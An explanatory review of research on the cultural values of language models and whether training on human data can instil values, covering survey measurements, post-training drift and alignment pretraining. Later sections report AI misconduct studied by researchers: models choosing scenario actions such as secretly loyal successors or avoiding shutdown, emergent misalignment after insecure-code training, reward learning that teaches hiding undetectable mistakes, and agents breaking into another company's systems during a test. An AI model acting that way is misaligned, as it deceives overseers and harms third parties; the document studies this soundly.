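*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), the most thorough check on the cultural map, compared 12 models with 88 countries. Most of the models were small, but they came from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers and included Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models declined to answer too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten were all in its self-expression half.

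Their exact positions were much less reliable. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39), a distance of 2.39. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41, about the distance between those two models, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. A model can also be consistent on most questions but not on one. When Nguyen and Ahmad reworded the instructions in 29 ways, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of them.

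For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable pairs of model and question, or 42 per cent. This is less damaging to the earlier findings than it sounds, because the denominator measures how much models differ from each other, not how much countries do. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even though the Western answer was clear. So the result undermines claims that one model is more Swedish than another, but not the claim that models in general are closer to Sweden than to Jordan.

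Some of the models' extreme positions may come from comparing a single respondent with a national average. GPT-4o and three other models always gave homosexuality the most tolerant score, 10 out of 10. A country's average can't reach 10 unless every person interviewed says 10, so these models will look more tolerant than any country.

Tao and colleagues suggested that the Western lean might come from the training text, the English prompts or the values of American developers. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the training text is the main cause, since three Qwen models trained on a great deal of Chinese were also in the self-expression half. But Chinese developers train on English text too, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English.

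### The language of the prompt

A model might give different answers in different languages. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave the same psychological tests to GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, in English and Chinese, running each test 100 times per language. Dolan (2026) describes the tasks in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. In one, the model chose a pair of overlapping circles to represent how close a person is to relatives or colleagues, and both models chose more overlap in Chinese. In Chinese, they also explained people's behaviour more by circumstances and less by personality, and recommended advertising slogans about the family over slogans about personal benefit.

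Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large" by the standards of behavioural science. They claim only that a model reproduces patterns in the text it learned from, not that it has a culture as people do. Telling the model in one English sentence that it was an average person born and living in China had much the same effect as asking in Chinese.

In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) looked for the same differences in eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They object that each of the original tasks had only 4 to 12 items. This is a serious weakness, because running an item 100 times doesn't show how a model would respond to other items. Sun and Wang used 30 to 60 items in each of their main experiments and found almost no overall effect of language. A few models showed an effect on particular tasks, but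 none did so consistently.

Their study isn't a close replication, though. Lu and colleagues hadn't released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. They also made the models justify every answer, which Khan and colleagues found can change a model's ratings a great deal. In the experiment about blaming circumstances or personality, Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu and colleagues had reported that this instruction alone makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it may have hidden part of any effect of language. Even so, three of the eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE, answered differently in the two languages.

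The effect of language therefore seems real for two older models on a few tasks, but there is little sign that it is general. Even where answers vary with the language, they may not match the differences between cultures. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with survey data from the corresponding countries. The answers changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. The model's judgements fit the survey data best for WEIRD countries. Language is a crude guide to culture in any case, since people in Mexico City and Madrid both speak Spanish.

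### Before and after post-training

Before releasing a pretrained model, companies teach it how to respond, a stage called post-training. They first show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually reward the answers people prefer. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that these procedures created disparities in how well models represent opinions from different countries.

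*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares three models (Bloom-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The training narrowed the range of values each model expressed and shifted the centre of that range. The direction of the shift differed between models, so such training doesn't simply make every model more Western.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change in the models' values happened during supervised fine-tuning, and it happened quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tends to avoid taking sides, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of the training.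 The same model trained on a set of artificial instructions became only one point more neutral and 15 points more supportive of immigration. Rewarding preferred answers afterwards usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express much the same values. It could change the model's values when the researchers used answers that differed clearly in the values they expressed.

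The clearest evidence about what each training stage contributes comes from a study of American political opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions that most Democrats answered one way and most Republicans another, and trained copies of the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. Among the answers that matched either party's, the share matching the Democrats' ranged from 0 to 99 per cent across the copies. The models in the study also exaggerated the mixture. If 70 per cent of the examples came from one party, a model typically sided with that party more than 70 per cent of the time.

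The answers also shifted, though less strongly, on questions that the training had not covered. A few thousand examples about some issues can't have taught the model what Democrats think about others. It had presumably learned in pretraining which opinions go together, much as Millidge thinks people do, and the examples only had to indicate which group to imitate. Pretraining supplies the contents of both parties' outlooks, so post-training needs comparatively little information to select one.

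The experiment compared groups within one country, so it doesn't show that a model could switch between countries as easily. Because Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left out pretraining, their study also can't show how much of a model's default comes from each stage of training.

### One culture, an average or many

A model that has learned the values of many societies should be able to answer as their members would when asked. Tao and colleagues tested this by telling models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This brought GPT-4o's answers closer to local values in 71 per cent of the countries and territories but moved them further away in some others, as the table shows.

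| Country or territory | GPT-4o's usual distance | Distance when told to answer as a local |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The result for Jordan is hard to explain if GPT-4o learned only one culture's values, though its training data may have included the published survey results. GPT-4o's usual answers happen to fall near Finland's on the map, but they don't come from a good model of Finland. When asked to answer as a Finn, it gave less Finnish answers, perhaps because it exaggerated descriptions of Finns in its training data.

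Khan and colleagues got worse results when they compared answers to 180 separate questions. With a similar instruction, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from those of real countries as the countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to about twice as far. The cultural map condenses ten answers into two scores, so mistakes on individual questions can cancel out, which can't happen when each question is compared separately. A model may therefore correctly describe Jordan as traditional but give the wrong answer when asked what Jordanians think about a particular matter.

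Models also appear to understate the differences between societies. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), their portrayals of different countries were all very similar and close to the middle of nearly every scale, unlike the real data. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that further training on survey answers can bring a model closer to a country's typical answers while making its answers less diverse. That is a large loss because most of the variation in the games and surveys that people took was between members of the same society.

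According to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), post-training and survey training erase much of the variation between cultures. Some of that variation may still be in the model. On one question where GPT-4o's answers had become nearly uniform, the researchers asked it to state the distribution of answers, then drew answers at random from it. This restored the variation, though accuracy fell by 12 points.

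These studies suggest that a model has default values and an uneven ability to represent others. The defaults lean towards those of rich Western countries, vary with the wording of the question, and match no actual society. They are not an average of humanity's values, which would be closer to Jordan's than GPT-4o's are. Models can represent other societies, but they capture a society's broad outlook better than its particular norms. They are probably worst at representing people who have written little. The surveys can't confirm this, because they compare a model with whole countries, and an Indonesian average includes hardly any Lamalerans. Whether a model would act on any of these values is a separate question.

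## Whether training on human data can replace a cultural upbringing

A child who grows up in Madrid learns what people there think about cousins marrying, and usually comes to think much the same. A language model can also learn what they think, by training on their writing. If this training did for the model what an upbringing does for the child, AI developers would not have to write down the cultural part of human values, however large it is. The cultural objection to a compact generator would still be right about people, but it would matter much less to engineers.

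This substitution argument needs four premises:

1. The data that people have produced contain the cultural part of human values.
2. A model that learns to predict the data learns what those values are.
3. The model comes to act on the values it has learned.
4. It still does so after later training.

Someone could accept the first two and reject the others. An anthropologist who has lived for 20 years among people who favour cousin marriage might be able to predict what they would think of any match, and still be unhappy if her own daughter married a cousin.

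### Attaching reward to a concept

Millidge argues most directly that training on human data could replace a cultural upbringing. He thinks people form concepts of value by prediction. If an AI does the same, developers could then reward it for acting on those concepts, much as praise and blame make a child care about honesty.

If this works, it avoids the obstacle Turner described, because unlike the genome, a developer can wait until pretraining is over and the concept exists somewhere in the network. Rewarding behaviour that expresses the concept might then strengthen it, even if nobody knows where it is.

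Millidge expects this to become easier as models grow, since a small model may have no concept of honesty for the reward to strengthen. He also thinks an AI has an advantage over people because developers don't have to build in drives like hunger, fear and jealousy, which often conflict with the values people profess.

His evidence was mostly informal. In 2023 he observed that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that anyone had rated songs about either man during training, so he inferred that the model had extended a general political leaning to a new case. This was a guess, because OpenAI had not published the ratings.

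Even if the effects of rewards spread to new cases, a developer may not know what the rewards have strengthened. Suppose raters reward a model whenever it admits a mistake. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to admit only the mistakes that a rater could find. Both would earn the same reward during training. Parents have this problem too, since punishing a child for lying may just teach the child to lie better. But parents can usually count on the child having other reasons to be honest, such as affection for the people they would be deceiving.

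Millidge thinks learning the concepts is the easiest part of the problem and says the greatest uncertainty is whether reward can reliably attach to them. The values would also have to hold up against people looking for ways around them and against the AI's own search for actions that score well.

### Raising an AI like a child

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Human Values Are Contingent* that we can't just raise an AI like a child and expect it to become a good citizen. Culture and history had the effects they did because of how they interacted with human brains. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to each event, and its history would have diverged further from ours each time.

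Yudkowsky and Soares use empathy as their main example. People often wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that early humans needed to predict who would help or betray them, and that the easiest method was to use their own brains as a model of other people's. Early humans imagined having the other person's knowledge and wishes, and noticed what thoughts followed. Because the brain didn't fully separate these imagined feelings from its own, seeing pain became unpleasant.

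Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training to reduce its errors, can't use this shortcut because the network doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a model of the people it has to predict. It has no toes and no pain signals, so it must learn from scratch how a person with a crushed toe behaves, and it could learn this without minding the injury. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the difference to that between a human arm and a robot arm, which works without blood.

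The point about history weakens the substitution argument less than the point about empathy does. The argument doesn't require an AI to live through the Middle Ages and the American Revolution to become an abolitionist. People have already lived through those events, and the model learns from the record they left. But a learner unlike a child might take only knowledge from that record and not the values a child would learn from it.

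In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son. For nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to many spoken requests, but she never spoke. Her brain evidently limited what she could learn from a human household. Language models have learned far more of human culture than Gua did, even though her brain was more like a human's than their design is. A humanlike brain therefore isn't necessary for learning a culture's content, but it may still be necessary for caring about it.

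Some people seem to learn their culture's norms without caring much about them. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, discusses people with psychopathy, who are much less sensitive than most people to ethical concerns. They also tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Railton takes this as a hint that ethical sensitivity and general intelligence develop together, in which case it might be hard to build a highly capable AI that lacked ethical sensitivity. However, he also describes people with Machiavellian personalities, who can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. To do this, they must understand other people's norms fairly well. Railton answers that exploiting a community takes different abilities from building one. That may be true, but a Machiavellian AI could still harm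 the people it exploited.

### Pretraining compared with growing up

Language models can train on far more language than a child hears. If a child hears 20,000 words a day, they hear about 130 million by the age of 18. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common estimate for English, that is about 3,000 times as much language as the child hears.

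Children need less data partly because they can take part in what they are learning about. A girl who isn't sure whether she may have the last piece of bread can reach for it and watch her grandmother's face. A model can't try anything out during pretraining, so it has to learn the rule from whatever people happened to write about such situations. If Henrich and Carruthers are right that children have innate help with learning norms, that would be another reason they need less.

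Punishment and praise also work differently for models than for children. People punish a child for insulting her aunt, whereas pretraining corrects a model only for predicting text badly. If a father in a novel tells his daughter that he would rather see her dead than married to her cousin, pretraining makes the model more likely to predict those words, just as it would if he had given his blessing. Training on human preferences is closer to upbringing because it rewards some answers over others. But in the standard collections that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the better and worse answers differ mostly in length, tone and style, so they probably teach a model little about right and wrong.

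A child usually learns one society's norms first and hears about others later. A language model learns to predict writing by people with conflicting values, such as slaveholders and abolitionists. It therefore learns many sets of values without learning which of them is its own. A child learns which values apply to her because people constantly tell her what they expect of girls or of members of her family. She can also copy people who seem similar to her, but it's unclear whom a language model should count as similar to itself.

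The order of learning differs too. Children learn not to hit their siblings years before they learn what an inheritance is, and can build later norms on earlier ones. In pretraining, a model may be trained on a judge's opinion about a disputed will before a nursery story about sharing. Recent lessons also seem to affect models more than they affect people, whose attitudes mostly stay stable in adulthood. When Tice and colleagues added examples of good or bad behaviour by AI systems to the training text, the examples changed a pretrained model's choices most if they came near the end.

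The largest difference between a child and a model may be in social drives. A child wants the people around her to be pleased with her, a drive that Byrnes calls Approval Reward. Pretraining gives a model detailed knowledge of pride and shame, because people write about them so much, but nothing in the training objective gives it a drive for approval.

### Learning by taking part

Railton thinks machines might acquire ethics in much the same way children do. He argues that children learn ethics largely through general abilities that they also use to learn language and physics. They continually predict what will happen next, and in the first few years they build a picture of what other people want, know and intend.

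He argues that prediction alone isn't enough. A baby who trusted no one until they had proved reliable would never learn whom to trust, so babies begin by trusting people and become more selective with experience. They also begin by cooperating. In their second year, toddlers try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward, and they share what they gain from working with a partner.

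Railton cites evidence from a range of cultures that three- and four-year-olds question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, so children don't simply adopt the values of the adults around them. A machine that only conformed to the values of the people it met would be unable to question rules in this way, and it would be dangerous if someone with bad intentions used it.

Railton's polls of his students at the University of Michigan suggest that moral intuitions depend on knowledge of people. He gave them two new versions of the trolley problem. In Beckon, a man on the far side of the track can't see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step in front of it, and his death will stop it from killing five workers. Between 60 and 70 per cent of students said you shouldn't beckon. In Wave, you can wave the five workers off the track, but another man will see you, step in the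 same direction and be killed. Between 70 and 90 per cent said you should wave. You don't touch the victim in either case, so reluctance to use physical force can't explain the difference.

Railton then asked whether the students would trust a roommate less for doing these things. Most said they would if the roommate had beckoned to the man, or pushed him off the bridge in the original problem, but not if the roommate had waved or pulled the switch. He infers that people judge an action partly by asking what kind of person would do it. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive. But if he is right, much of moral intuition is knowledge about character, which a model could plausibly learn from text, because knowing what sort of person is speaking helps to predict what they will say.

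Railton proposes starting machines off with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, then letting them learn by working with people. A machine might answer customers' complaints, keep an elderly person company or learn when to push forward and when to give way in a crowded car park. He says he has no expertise in building such a system. He doesn't think it would need feelings, since governments and companies make commitments and follow rules without having feelings. But it would need to model what others want and give their goals weight for their own sake.

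That last requirement is the hardest to meet, and taking part in society might not be enough. Toddlers who help strangers already have some motive to help. A machine without one could learn from years of customer service that cooperation benefits it, and stop cooperating when the benefit ended. Railton argues that even machines far more intelligent than people should find us more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", but this depends on our still having something to offer them. His proposal therefore relies on developers to supply the cooperative disposition that evolution supplied in children. That disposition might take little information to describe, as the compact view would predict, but developers would still have to find out how to build it in.

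### Training text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether text affects a model's choices as well as its knowledge. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and changed only the material about AI. One version got ordinary web text, and another got the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added millions of artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

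The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the old AI's goals. The misaligned action always offered an advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers had based some questions on articles and interviews, and written the artificial documents to match those questions. Other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

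| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on questions without matching documents, and worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of the documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, so the model learned what the temptation was as well as the right response. Stich's explanation of why moral teaching uses so many parables might also apply here, since these documents were in effect millions of short parables.

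This is good evidence that a model can act on what it learned in pretraining, at least when it is choosing between two written options. But it is also a problem for the substitution argument. All four models had trained on nearly the same enormous body of human writing about honesty, loyalty and abuse of power, yet the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action almost half the time. Its choices improved greatly only when the researchers added stories about how an AI should behave. Evidently, the model couldn't work out which norms applied to it from a general knowledge of human norms.

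The percentages should be read with some caution. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would have scored 50 per cent. The 45 per cent figure may therefore mean that a small model had little preference either way, not that it had learned to be bad. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, wrote all the questions, and the good options may have shared a style that the models learned to recognise. Training was also too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat, so they couldn't see how much the results varied by chance.

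### What later training changes

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety-related examples, and tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples in its pretraining text chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one with ordinary text. So the effect of the good examples lasted through post-training, and ordinary post-training didn't make up for the lack of them.

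After post-training, the model given bad examples unexpectedly behaved better than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training may remove a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it clearly. The model given good examples became slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests rather than deception or power. Leading companies use much more extensive post-training, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last through it.

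The first stage of post-training can change a model's opinions even when nobody intends it to. Bhatia and colleagues used two collections of examples that exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions. But in the collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72 per cent of the relevant answers were neutral on the issue, while in the artificial collection 67 per cent were supportive.

To test whether later rewards could reverse such a change, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained models to prefer one side or the other. The result depended on the method. Proximal policy optimisation, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, hardly changed the answers about immigration. The share of supportive answers stayed the same when training rewarded support, and fell by only two percentage points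 when it rewarded opposition. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate model to score them, greatly strengthened a view the model already tended to express, but moved the model only part of the way towards a view it had rarely expressed.

What a model learns first in post-training can thus be hard to undo, as it can be for a child, though here what the model learns first seems to depend on incidental features of the dataset. However, these were contested political questions. A model whose answers about immigration change easily might give much more stable answers about whether to poison someone.

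Evidence from 2025 suggests that even those values can change. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards the models sometimes gave harmful advice or expressed hostility to people in conversations unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the models must have been affected by what the examples implied about the assistant.

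Railton's students drew a similar conclusion about the roommate who pushed a man off a bridge. Training on harmful answers may make a model more likely to say whatever a harmful character would say. If so, emergent misalignment supports the second premise, because a model could hardly become bad in so many unrelated ways unless it had learned what people regard as bad. But it also undermines the fourth premise. A person with a normal upbringing who takes a job writing shoddy software doesn't usually start recommending poison, and some of these models did something close to that.

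Better pretraining text doesn't yet seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that the benefits of their good examples lasted through further training on harmless material, but the examples did not protect models against it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of one that let a model learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere.

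Pretraining still had some influence on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues recorded models' internal activity in response to test questions before the narrow training, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This worked with activity from both the pretrained model and the version that had learned to follow instructions. Misalignment was also much worse on some questions than on others. What a model learned earlier may therefore affect where it becomes misaligned, though this correlation can't show which parts of the training text were responsible.

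In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents probably broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's investigation. Current models can easily explain why people condemn such break-ins, so the incident illustrates that knowing a norm doesn't ensure following it. It doesn't show whether the agents never acquired the value behind the norm or lost it in later training.

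### How far each premise holds

The first premise is largely true of the values of big, literate societies, and people also write a great deal about the effects of their innate drives. The premise is false for much of what people in Lamalera know about dividing a whale, and more computing power won't help unless somebody records the rules.

Prediction seems to teach models a lot about what people value, as the second premise requires, although models know some societies much better than others. No one has found a kind of norm that people can describe clearly in writing but models can't learn.

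The third premise is true only if something also determines which values a model acts on. A model can act on values from its training text, but it has learned the values of too many people to act on all of them. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, examples of AI systems behaving well determined which values the model acted on. Post-training does this in commercial models, as do a child's family and her wish to please them in an ordinary upbringing.

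The fourth premise has the weakest support. Good effects of pretraining lasted through one fairly simple course of post-training, but training on a narrow set of bad examples can damage a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Developers can test for this damage and try to repair it, so the premise might become true of a carefully trained system, though it isn't true of training on human data in general.

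If these judgements are right, developers who train a model on human data can skip most of the work of writing out a culture's norms. They still have to make the model care about the right norms and keep caring about them, a task that parents can leave partly to their children's innate drives.
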